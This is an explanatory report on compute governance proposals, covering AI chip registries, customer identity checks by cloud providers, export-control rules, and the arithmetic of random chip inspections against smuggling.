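# Licensed intermediaries for AI compute: registering chips and verifying cloud customers

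## What would a compute intermediary check, and when?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, and most AI chips go into data centres. Compute is the computing power that the chips supply, whether a developer owns the hardware or rents time on it. Since about 2023, a small literature has proposed compute intermediaries, third parties separate from both buyer and seller. An intermediary would keep a chip registry (a record of individual AI chips, their holders and their transfers), confirm customers' identities before a data centre gives them access, or do both. Few such bodies exist, but US law already requires chip sellers and data centres to ask some of the same questions themselves.

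### From a chip to a rented hour

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the supply of chips from all five. The chips differ in performance, so Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents", after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. American export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. The usual unit for the work a developer gets out of the hardware is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. The size of a training run is the total number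 of FLOP it took.

Nvidia plans to charge large customers about $55,000 for each of its newest chips, called Rubin, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Those customers buy the chips in racks, which are tall cabinets of servers. A Rubin rack holds 72 chips, four in each of its 18 server trays, and the server maker Supermicro has begun shipping them, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Morgan Stanley puts the price of a rack at $7.8 million, nearly double that of the previous generation. The brokerage Bernstein, using later memory prices, puts it at $9.1 million, according to 卜's Chinese-language article *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (June 2026). On Bernstein's numbers, a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power would hold about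 3,557 racks and cost some $47 billion, including the building. A register would need around 256,000 entries to list every chip in that one data centre.

Most people who use AI chips rent them from a compute provider, a company that sells computing power by the hour, and reach them over a network. Export lawyers call this remote access. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and those that specialise in renting out AI chips are called neoclouds. One neocloud, Nebius, raised its price for an H100 to $4.50 an hour, effective 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At that rate, renting 1,000 H100s for 30 days costs about $3.2 million.

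A complete list of AI chip owners would miss two of the world's most important users, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent nearly all of their compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute it tracked at the end of 2025. By then, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Compute can also pass through more than one provider before it reaches the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

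### Why the proposals start with hardware

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute, and a government that wanted to control who builds powerful models could in principle start with any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for compute. Once a dataset or an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, can do only a limited amount of work in an hour, so the capacity one user takes is unavailable to others. Whoever physically holds the chip can also stop everyone else from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable.

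Chips can also be counted, at least at the level of companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives an estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI bases these estimates largely on company revenue and analysts' reports, and its separate estimate of the compute that Chinese companies own leaves out smuggled chips. These figures don't show where any particular chip is.

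The supply chain also depends on a few companies. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) also lists the memory maker SK Hynix as a chokepoint. Chip design is less concentrated than it was, since every hyperscaler now develops its own chips and Nvidia's market share has fallen to about 70%. But TSMC makes those in-house chips too, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The spread of designers therefore matters little to a scheme that numbers chips when they are made, as long as the same factory makes them. Huawei is a harder case, because a register that depended on American, Dutch and Taiwanese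 cooperation would have little power over a Chinese designer.

The argument is strongest for training the largest models, which takes tens of thousands of chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues concede that running a single copy of a finished model may take a few dozen chips. A finished model is also a file that people can copy.

### Two checks

One of the two checks establishes which chip is being checked and who holds it. It is meant to catch diversion, the movement of a chip, or of its use, to a party that is not allowed to have it. The checker compares an identifier on the chip with a record, and the record with the person or company that claims to have the chip. Two technical aids could make this check harder to cheat. With attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity or state, using a secret key inside it. Location verification establishes where the chip is, for example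 by timing its replies to trusted servers.

The other check is on the customer. Banks call it a know-your-customer check, or KYC, and it establishes the customer's identity, its ownership and the risk it poses. The name on a contract may belong to a shell company with no business of its own, so the checker looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm. Private companies already do similar work for governments in other industries. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks, which must keep records and act against money laundering.

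Neither check can replace the other. Even a perfect chip registry would show only that a neocloud owns 10,000 chips, not who uses them. Smuggled chips running in a private data centre would escape customer checks, even if every honest provider did those checks perfectly.

### One chip, from factory to cloud

A Rubin chip begins as a pattern on a silicon wafer at TSMC and gets a serial number after cutting, packaging and testing. This is the easiest point to open a record because so few factories are involved. It is also hard to evade, since a smuggler who wanted chips with no record would need a factory close to the state of the art. No chip is blocked at this stage, but a buyer or an inspector can later refuse one that has no record.

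The chip's next holder is often a server assembler, which builds it into a rack that may then pass through a reseller. At each sale, the seller could be required to wait until the checker has cleared the buyer. A check could also take place at export, where for many destinations the seller already needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, and during that time the chip has a buyer on paper but nobody can observe it in use, so a check on arrival, before the rack goes live, would be useful.

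Once the rack is running, the provider rents out time on it. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international non-profit that would register AI chips and their owners, would record each rental as a temporary transfer. The owner may later resell the chip, which gives another chance to check the buyer. Finally, someone reports the chip destroyed, lost or stolen. That report cannot prevent anything, but a large batch of chips reported destroyed would justify an inspection.

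Whether these checks block a transfer or only document it depends on when they happen. *OHGOOD* suggests that parties report a sale or rental within, for example, seven days of it. A register with that deadline would help investigators find a diverted chip and could be used to cut off a company that keeps breaking the rules, but it would not stop the first bad sale. Preventing that sale would require the seller to hold the goods until the sale was cleared against the register.

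### One customer, from application to first use

Suppose a start-up in Singapore asks a neocloud in Europe for 1,000 H100s. It opens an account and gives a name, an address and a means of payment. The neocloud can refuse the start-up at this stage if its documents fail verification. The neocloud then checks who owns the start-up, because a company that has described itself accurately may still belong to a parent company in Shanghai.

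Whether that matters depends on the size of the order. A US rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a licence to give a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 H100s. The start-up's 1,000 H100s come to roughly 16 million TPP, so the neocloud would need a licence from BIS before switching them on, though it would not need one for 700.

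The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a further check that is not yet in practice. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would confirm that notification before granting access to the chips. This would apply only to large training runs, at least at first. The neocloud then issues the login details and the first job starts.

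Checks are still useful after a customer first uses the service, although only a check before then can prevent access altogether. The start-up might change hands, or quietly double its order. A provider bills by the hour, so it knows how much compute each customer uses. Heim and colleagues think it could probably also tell large-scale training from the everyday running of a model without reading the customer's code or data. Checking customers has an advantage over checking chips because a provider can suspend an account, while a seller can't cut off access to a rack it has already shipped to the wrong buyer.

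A rule written only for customers would not cover Google DeepMind, which runs on chips that its parent company owns. Heim and colleagues want such internal use to count as well, so that a developer cannot avoid a check by using its own company's chips.

### Registers, licences and who might do the checking

A register records facts, and being listed on it does not grant permission. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank that proposed registering the developers of large models, compares it with company registration, which lets people see that a firm they deal with is not a sham. A licence is permission that an authority can refuse, limit or take back. In a KYC check, one party looks into another, and the result may be used for either registration or licensing. Car hire involves all three. The vehicle register shows who owns the car, the driving licence shows who may drive, and the clerk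 does a KYC check by comparing the licence photo with the customer's face.

Licensing schemes differ in what they license. BIS licenses transactions, while the UN board's scheme could lead to licences for AI developers. A government might also license the intermediaries that do the checking, which is a separate proposal.

Four kinds of organisation could do the checks. The first is the state, and a 2023 essay in the magazine *Asterisk* describes a government agency as the most plausible keeper of a chip registry. The second is the chip seller, since it deals with the first buyer. The third is the compute provider, which Heim and colleagues argue for. They call it an intermediary because it sits between AI companies and regulators, although it also sells the compute. The fourth is an independent body, which would be an intermediary in the narrower sense. Examples include the non-profit in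 *OHGOOD* and the industry association or watchdog organisation mentioned in *Asterisk*.

### What the checks are for

Enforcing export controls is the most immediate aim, and the one backed by law. It requires knowing whether a forbidden party has obtained a chip or the use of one. An intermediary with only this aim can ignore most domestic customers.

A government that wants to know who can train powerful models has to add up the compute that each developer owns or rents, at home and abroad. Heim and colleagues made this point about a 2023 US executive order that told providers to identify only foreign customers, and they proposed extending the records to the domestic customers who use the most compute.

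Verifying an international agreement requires even more, because each side has to convince a rival that has good reason to doubt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty meant to hold off AI far beyond human ability until developers can build it safely. It sets out ways of locating chips that are already in use. A registry that began with next year's production would be some help against smuggling from the first day, but it would omit the chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025, which a treaty would also need to cover. Those chips amount to at least 20 million H100-equivalents.

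## How would a chip be registered and followed from factory to disposal?

BIS has no central register of who owns which AI chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that it create one. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a buyer has received over the years but not how many it still has. The nearest thing to a register in American law is the requirement that data centres approved in advance by BIS as "validated end users" keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

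OHGOOD, the proposed international non-profit, would go much further and follow each chip from manufacture to destruction. The name stands for Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

### Which chips would count

OHGOOD would register any chip that could feasibly do a significant part of training a high-risk model. That clearly includes a Rubin and excludes a phone processor. The proposal gives a reason to lean towards including the chips in between: the register's staff could easily remove a chip that turned out not to matter, but would struggle to trace one they had left out. But companies and governments would agree more readily to a narrow scope.

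Chip designers also adapt their products to the thresholds that rules set. Nvidia developed the H800 and the H20 to stay within US export limits. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, still think a performance threshold can work. They argue that smuggling replaced legal workarounds after BIS revised its definition in October 2023, which implies that the definition covered the chips that mattered. The H20 is evidence against this, since Nvidia designed it to comply with the revised definition. But designers have less reason to avoid registration than an export ban, because a registered chip can still be sold. Aarne and Petrie would set the threshold for registration low. Registering an extra chip adds little burden, and a government that later wanted stricter oversight of that type of chip would already know where those chips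 were.

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require governments to register clusters rather than individual chips. The rule covers any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two servers with eight H100s each could sit in the same building unregistered, but adding a third would bring all 24 chips under the rule. This threshold spares hobbyists, but it also gives developers a reason to keep each site just under the limit and spread one training run across many sites over the internet. The treaty forbids splitting clusters for that purpose, but enforcing the ban would require detecting the split. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers tracking individual chips especially effective against this tactic, because the developer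 would need a large supply of smuggled or secretly made chips.

### A printed number or a built-in key

Most manufacturers already give each chip a serial number, which a warehouse worker can read in seconds and match to a record without switching anything on. But this check confirms only that the label is there. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Supermicro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. Part of the alleged scheme was to replace the missing hardware with non-working replica servers that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who read only the stickers would not have detected the substitution.

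OHGOOD therefore looks for an identifier that is hard to remove, hard to forge and readable by software. A secret key inside the chip comes closest. The manufacturer puts the key into the chip and sends the register a matching public key, which can be used to check the chip's signatures but not to produce them. Later, a checker can send the chip a random number to sign and use the public key on record to verify the signature. Because the number is new each time, replaying an old answer doesn't work.

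Nvidia already fuses keys into each H100 at manufacture, and the chip can produce signed reports about itself, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For processors without such keys, a separate security chip costs less than a dollar, compared with $40,000 or more for the processor, according to OHGOOD. But the security circuit would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor, or a smuggler could move it to another board. Sastry and colleagues mention another option, the physically unclonable function, which derives a fingerprint from tiny accidental differences between chips. Ansari notes that its security and feasibility still need research.

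A valid signature proves that a chip with the right key was switched on and reachable when the checker asked. It doesn't prove who owns the chip. It also doesn't prove where the chip is, because the answer can travel over a network from another building or country, so location needs a separate check. A missing answer is harder to interpret, because stolen chips, broken chips and chips still in their crates all fail to respond.

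Someone with a laboratory and unlimited time alone with a chip may also be able to extract its key and impersonate the chip. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studied a possible US register in 2024, concluded that security features on chips would be hard to introduce and probably possible to bypass, and it expected the government to do without them. The keys in the H100 weaken the claim that such features would be hard to introduce, but Ansari still sees a substantial gap between today's commercial security and what would withstand a hostile state.

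Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers as a quick screen and a signature from a running chip as confirmation. OHGOOD would start with the identifiers chips already have and improve them later.

### Enrolment and sale

At enrolment, the manufacturer's computers would send the register the chip's identifier and technical details. The entry would then list the chip's owner, the people who ultimately control that owner, and any renter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which describes a "pause button" system for stopping training runs above a set size, would add the chip's location and the declared purpose of its use. OHGOOD leaves precise locations to a later stage, while the draft treaty requires them from the start. The treaty also requires details of how the chips in a cluster connect to each other, because these connections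 affect what the cluster can train.

All of these designs depend on the factory declaring every chip it makes. Sastry and colleagues think a factory is unlikely to hide part of its output, but they suggest catching any that does by putting instruments on its production machines or checking its purchases of materials.

Once a chip leaves the factory, the number of companies to watch grows quickly. Some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders, and others from resellers supplied by a few big distributors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as a diffuse network of small firms around the world. Under current US law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless Nvidia knew of the reseller's plan to divert it or ignored warning signs of such a plan.

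OHGOOD's most important rule is that the buyer must confirm each transfer. A reseller might sell ten chips to a smuggler and report that they went to a university. If the seller's report were enough, the register would list the university as the owner without its knowledge. Under OHGOOD's rule, the reseller remains the recorded owner until the university confirms that it has the chips. Another reason to require confirmation from the buyer is that a buyer can prove it has a chip by getting the chip to sign something, while a seller has no comparable way to prove that it no longer has one.

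OHGOOD would ask both the buyer and seller to confirm each sale, which catches mistakes and makes the seller answerable for a false entry. It wouldn't require a signature from every chip at every sale, because resellers rarely unpack a server and plug it in. A buyer and seller could therefore lie together, for example by having a shell company confirm that it received ten chips that went directly to someone else. To guard against this, OHGOOD would check each company's identity and owners when the company opens an account, so the check doesn't have to be repeated at every sale.

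The seven-day deadline for reporting a transfer is an example in the proposal and doesn't come from any calculation. A short deadline is useful because the register lists the wrong holder until the update arrives, and a chip can change hands several times in a month. The deadline matters more if the record determines who is to blame, as it would under *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which would hold the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip. Under that rule, a seller wants its name off the record quickly, and a buyer has a reason to count the chips before confirming. The draft treaty would instead require the parties to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips and to wait for approval.

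### Small buyers

Many chips that can train a model can also run games or render films. OHGOOD would stop following a chip once it reached a low-risk owner. The decision would depend on the chip, the size of the order and the buyer. Chips that cost $40,000 or have almost no use outside AI would generally stay on the register, and gaming cards ordered by the thousand might too. Warning signs in a buyer include a vague identity, an odd method of payment and recent purchases of large amounts of memory or many network cards.

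The retailer would record that the chip had gone to a low-risk buyer, along with something like an order number. If the chip later turned up at a company training high-risk models, an investigator could ask the retailer who had bought it. Auditors would also check retailers that recorded large numbers of chips as going to low-risk buyers.

A high-risk organisation that bought such a chip second-hand would be responsible for putting it back on the register, since it is more likely than a private seller to know the rules. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because somebody who quietly collects 2,000 cards from private sellers may be the only person who knows about all the sales, and OHGOOD would rely on that person to report them. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments reduce the number of small owners by limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards renting,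 which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. The register would then have fewer hard cases, but small users would depend on the big providers.

### Rental

The seven-day deadline would also apply to rentals. If a rental had no fixed end, the provider would say so, fill in the date later, and report any extension or early finish. A chip rented by the hour could have 24 users in a day, so the reporting would have to be automatic. OHGOOD suggests that customers authorise their cloud provider to write to their accounts on the register, much as people let one website use their login from another. Small rentals could get the same light treatment as small purchases.

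Al Ramiah and colleagues cover cloud customers with a separate system of identity checks and limit the chip record to whoever has the hardware. Their chip record would be simpler and change far less often. But an investigator who wanted to know who used a particular chip last March would have to combine two sets of records, and the provider might not have recorded which chips served which customer.

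### Failure, loss and old age

OHGOOD predicts few reports of large numbers of chips lost or destroyed. Owners guard such valuable equipment, and a company that upgrades usually sells its old chips. The exceptions are customers such as intelligence agencies, which destroy old hardware so that nobody can recover data from its memory.

Chips fail at a fairly low rate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 256,000 chips would replace about 1,150 annually. A register could use such figures as a baseline. An owner of 10,000 chips would be expected to report about 45 failures a year, so a report of 500 would justify a visit. The study covered two older models, the A100 and the H100, and newer chips would need their own baselines.

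A repair shop may be able to get a broken chip working again, so a failure report doesn't prove that the chip is permanently out of use. The draft treaty would count a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction, and it would ban the sale of parts without permission. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility. OHGOOD calls only for a report, with an investigation if many chips are reported, so an owner could divert a few chips a month by reporting them as broken.

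Working chips could leave the register as well. OHGOOD would relax or end the requirements for a generation of chips once it became obsolete for cutting-edge AI, though the proposal sets no age. If governments mainly want to monitor the leading developers, old chips matter less each year because those developers keep buying new ones. But if the aim is to prevent people from gaining a particular dangerous capability, a chip's age is a poor guide to when it can safely leave the register. As Sastry and colleagues point out, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance every year, so an old chip can do more than it could when it was new.

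The H100 came out in 2022 but isn't obsolete in the rental market, and Nebius raised the chip's rental price in October 2026. Under the draft treaty, chips would have no retirement age and would stay on the register until they were certified as destroyed.

### Who would report to whom

OHGOOD, a non-profit, would take reports directly from companies in every country but couldn't force them to report. Under the proposal, a treaty, national regulators or a refundable deposit on each chip would put pressure on companies to do so.

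Convergence Analysis would have BIS, which already has legal powers, run the register. In 2024 Convergence Analysis thought that enrolling new chips would need the cooperation of only two or three American companies, since Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips. That count left out the in-house chips that every hyperscaler now designs, so a register limited to two or three sellers would miss a good part of the supply.

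Resale abroad is a bigger problem for BIS, which would have to make a reseller in Malaysia, for example, report a sale to a customer in Thailand. The US foreign direct product rule already controls some goods made abroad with American technology, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report their dealings with each other. It thinks the rule would need a drastic expansion, backed by the threat of cutting companies off from American suppliers, and expects US allies to object.

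Al Ramiah and colleagues avoid this by giving the record to an international technical body and leaving punishment to national governments. The body would flag a suspicious pattern, and a national regulator could then refuse an export licence or open an investigation.

| Design | Who reports | Who receives the reports | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHGOOD | Manufacturers, buyers, sellers and compute providers | An international non-profit | National regulators, if a treaty or national law empowers them |
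| Sastry and colleagues | Chip producers, sellers and resellers | The keeper of a shared ledger, not specified | Regulators, after an audit |
| Convergence Analysis | Manufacturers, and companies that transfer chips | BIS | BIS |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chip factories, manufacturers and later holders | An international technical body | National regulators |
| The draft treaty | Owners, through their governments | The treaty's technical body | Member governments and the treaty's council |

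The draft treaty asks governments for an updated register every 90 days, compared with every seven days in OHGOOD, but the advance notice of transfers would show some of what happened between updates.

### Counting the chips already sold

To register chips already in use, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based mainly on manufacturers' sales records. Officials would compare owners' declarations with the sales of manufacturers, distributors and server builders. If the records showed 40,000 chips sold in a country and owners there declared 37,000, the other 3,000 would have broken, left the country or gone undeclared. Officials would first ask the dealers who sold them.

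Aarne and Petrie expect such a census to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export rules already require these companies to keep records. They don't expect it to be complete, because a government could run a secret data centre or make companies falsify their records.

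Under the draft treaty, officials would identify clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years. Most chips are in big clusters, so most would be registered early. This timetable doesn't match the treaty's main text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit.

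Smuggled chips are the hardest to count because the people who have them won't declare them. The treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That is 0.5% to 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of that year. *The Closing Window* urges governments to start looking for existing stockpiles now, before the hardware becomes too difficult to track.

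### A ledger for one server

The ledger below follows an imaginary server with eight H100s, numbered 1 to 8. It leaves out the reseller that would usually stand between the distributor and the final buyer. It includes an entry for installation, which OHGOOD doesn't require, though the draft treaty does track new chips until installation.

| Day | Event | Who reports it | Evidence | Chips accounted for |
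|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manufacturer enrols chips 1–8 | Manufacturer | Serial numbers and public keys | 8 |
| 20 | Server builder buys the chips and fits them into a server | Both companies | All eight sign during testing | 8 |
| 45 | Distributor buys the server | Both companies | Labels and shipping papers | 8 |
| 60 | Neocloud buys the server | Both companies | Labels and shipping papers | 8 |
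| 100 | Neocloud installs the server | Neocloud | All eight sign | 8 |
| 110 | Start-up rents the server for 90 days | Neocloud, with the start-up's authorisation | Rental record | 8 |
| 700 | Chip 5 fails | Neocloud | Failure report | 7 working, 1 broken |
| 730 | Disposal facility destroys chip 5 | Facility | Destruction certificate | 7 working, 1 destroyed |
| 1,500 | University buys the other seven | Both parties | All seven sign | 7 working, 1 destroyed |

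Now suppose a thief in the distributor's warehouse takes chip 6 and leaves a dead replica with a copied label. The neocloud receives the server on day 60, finds eight labels and confirms the purchase within a week. On day 100 it switches the server on and only seven chips sign, so the installation entry is the first to show a discrepancy.

The register shows that a chip is missing but not who took it. Chip 6 last signed on day 20, and three companies had the server between then and day 100. Blaming the latest recorded holder would make the neocloud responsible, even though it had to confirm eight chips before it could test any of them. The seven-day deadline is too short for hardware that may wait weeks for installation. The register could treat the buyer's first confirmation as provisional until the chips have signed.

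If the register relied only on printed numbers, the theft might never be discovered. The neocloud would soon notice that chip 6 didn't work, but it would probably assume the chip was faulty and report a failure, which the register would record as an ordinary breakdown.

If a chip disappeared later, while the neocloud owned the server, the loss would be discovered at resale. The neocloud might report selling seven chips on day 1,500, but the university would find that only six signed and would refuse to confirm the seventh.

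The neocloud could avoid that by selling chip 5 to a smuggler on day 700 and reporting it broken. The total would still come to eight. One reported failure wouldn't look unusual, since at a failure rate of 0.45% a year, about one eight-chip server in 28 loses a chip annually. Only the entry for day 730 could expose the lie, because the disposal facility would be expecting a chip that never arrived. But the neocloud could send a scrap chip labeled with chip 5's number. A broken chip often can't produce a cryptographic signature, so the facility might have only the printed label to check.

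## How can anyone tell whether the registry's records are true?

Every entry in a chip registry starts as a report, usually from a company with money at stake. Suppose a neocloud reports that it keeps 10,000 chips in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The registry's staff could compare that report with other companies' records, send an inspector, or collect signed replies from the chips over a network. Each method misses some lies that another would catch, so most proposals combine them.

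### Comparing reports

The cheapest method is reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of records that should agree. If a distributor reports selling 1,000 chips to a university and the university reports receiving 960, the registry's staff can ask about the 40 missing serial numbers. Aarne and Petrie's census would reconcile national totals in the same way. Once a registry exists, software can run these comparisons every day without anyone physically inspecting the chips.

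The comparison fails if the buyer and seller agree on the same lie. The registry then needs evidence from someone outside the deal, such as the electricity company. Bernstein's figures for a one-gigawatt data centre imply about 3.9 kilowatts per Rubin chip, including its share of the cooling, so 10,000 chips under heavy load should draw about 39 megawatts. A meter reading of 10 megawatts would mean many chips were idle or missing.

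Ansari considers power monitoring ready for this kind of coarse check. But a meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari notes that nobody has published figures on how often the two would be confused. A front company could also fill the building with other machines.

### Random inspection

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed combining a registry with random physical checks in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. BIS would keep a register of exported AI chips, and owners would have to report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Every two weeks, BIS would pick some chips at random and tell their owners to present them for inspection at short notice.

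An inspector could visit the data centre, which the paper calls the gold standard. To save money, BIS could instead have the owner mail the chip to one of about 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff there would scan its identifier, look for signs of tampering, check the package receipts to see where it came from, and return it within a day or two. The check depends largely on BIS setting a deadline so short that a chip in China or Russia couldn't arrive in time without the owner taking a serious risk of detection. Such a deadline could plausibly work for an owner in Malaysia, but it is less likely to work for one in Hanoi, which is a few hours' drive from the Chinese border.

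If the chip did not arrive, or arrived with signs of tampering, BIS could investigate the owner and earlier holders, visit the owner's premises, or issue a temporary order denying the owner further controlled goods.

Removing working chips for inspection would add little to the work of data centres, which already replace chips that break. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of chips fail each year, or 100 in every 2,000, while the inspections would need only one in 2,000. At the 0.45% replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite for newer chips, data centres would replace nine in every 2,000, so inspection would still be a small addition. The newest hardware is harder to mail, because an owner might have to take all four chips in a Rubin server tray out of service to send one.

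### How many chips to check

The sampling arithmetic starts from the chance of finding nothing wrong. If 1% of the chips on a register are missing, one random check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. Two checks both land on present chips with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and *n* checks with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The inspectors need enough checks to make that probability small. Fist and Grunewald's formula is:

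*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

Here *S* is the number of chips on the register, *N* is the number missing, *p* is the desired chance of finding at least one gap, and ln is the natural logarithm. In their example, smugglers have taken 10,000 of a million exported chips, enough for a large training cluster. A 90% chance of finding at least one gap takes 229 checks. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, which they round up to 500, or one for every 2,000 chips.

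The formula allows the same chip to be picked twice, which hardly matters with a million chips. On a register of 10,000, inspectors would need slightly fewer checks if they never checked the same chip twice.

| Chips missing from a register of 10,000 | Checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one gap | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 22 | 29 |
| 100 (1%) | about 227 | about 295 |
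| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,060 | about 2,590 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,000 | 9,500 |

Sampling can find large-scale smuggling with few checks, but it is a poor way to find a few stolen chips. The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing. If 1% are missing, detecting this with 95% confidence takes about 299 checks on a register of a million chips, and almost the same number on a register of 10,000. But a smuggler needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the register they make up. Ten thousand chips are 1% of a million but only 0.1% of ten million, and CNAS estimates that inspectors would need about 5,000 checks a year in the latter case.

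A clean result doesn't show that every chip is present. If the staff checked 295 chips from a register of 10,000 and found them all, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 100 were missing. But a register with 50 missing chips would still pass that test about 22% of the time.

The numbers also depend on inspectors spreading their checks over the whole register. Suppose 100 owners have 100 chips each, and one of them has sold all its chips to a smuggler. If inspectors save on travel by visiting three owners and checking all 300 of their chips, they have a 3% chance of choosing the owner who sold. If they instead check 300 chips picked at random from the whole register, they have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors can afford to spread their checks this way if chips are mailed in, which is a better argument for mailing than the saving on each inspection.

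Fist and Grunewald would also check risky buyers more often than trusted ones, and exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. Checking risky buyers more often makes sense if BIS can tell which buyers are risky. The exemption would be easy to abuse, since 300 shell companies buying eight chips each could collect 2,400 chips without inspection.

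The checks also have to be accurate. If a replica or a borrowed chip fooled the inspector half the time, finding a 1% gap with 95% confidence would take about 590 checks instead of 295. Honest owners are also likely to fail some checks. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, about one chip in a sample of 295 would have broken in the past year, and its owner might not have updated the record. One failed check is therefore a reason to ask questions, while several failures at the same owner would be much harder to explain innocently.

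### What changed in 2025

Two years later, the same researchers no longer recommended random inspections. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) judged manual, one-off checks insufficient because smugglers can easily deceive inspectors and can combine many small orders into one large cluster.

Their main example comes from the news site The Information. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia sent inspectors. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

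This case is strong evidence against relying on a single inspection soon after delivery, but weaker evidence against the 2023 design, which would have kept those chips eligible for random inspection after they left Malaysia. At one check a year for every 2,000 chips, BIS would have had about a 70% chance of asking to inspect at least one of the 2,400 within a year. By then the chips would have been in China for months and the shell company might have vanished, so the inspections would have exposed the diversion but not reversed it.

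Nvidia's own counts also go out of date unless someone repeats them, because even an accurate count holds only for the day it was made. US and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, over suspected diversion, which it denies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia had counted every one of its GPUs at Megaspeed.

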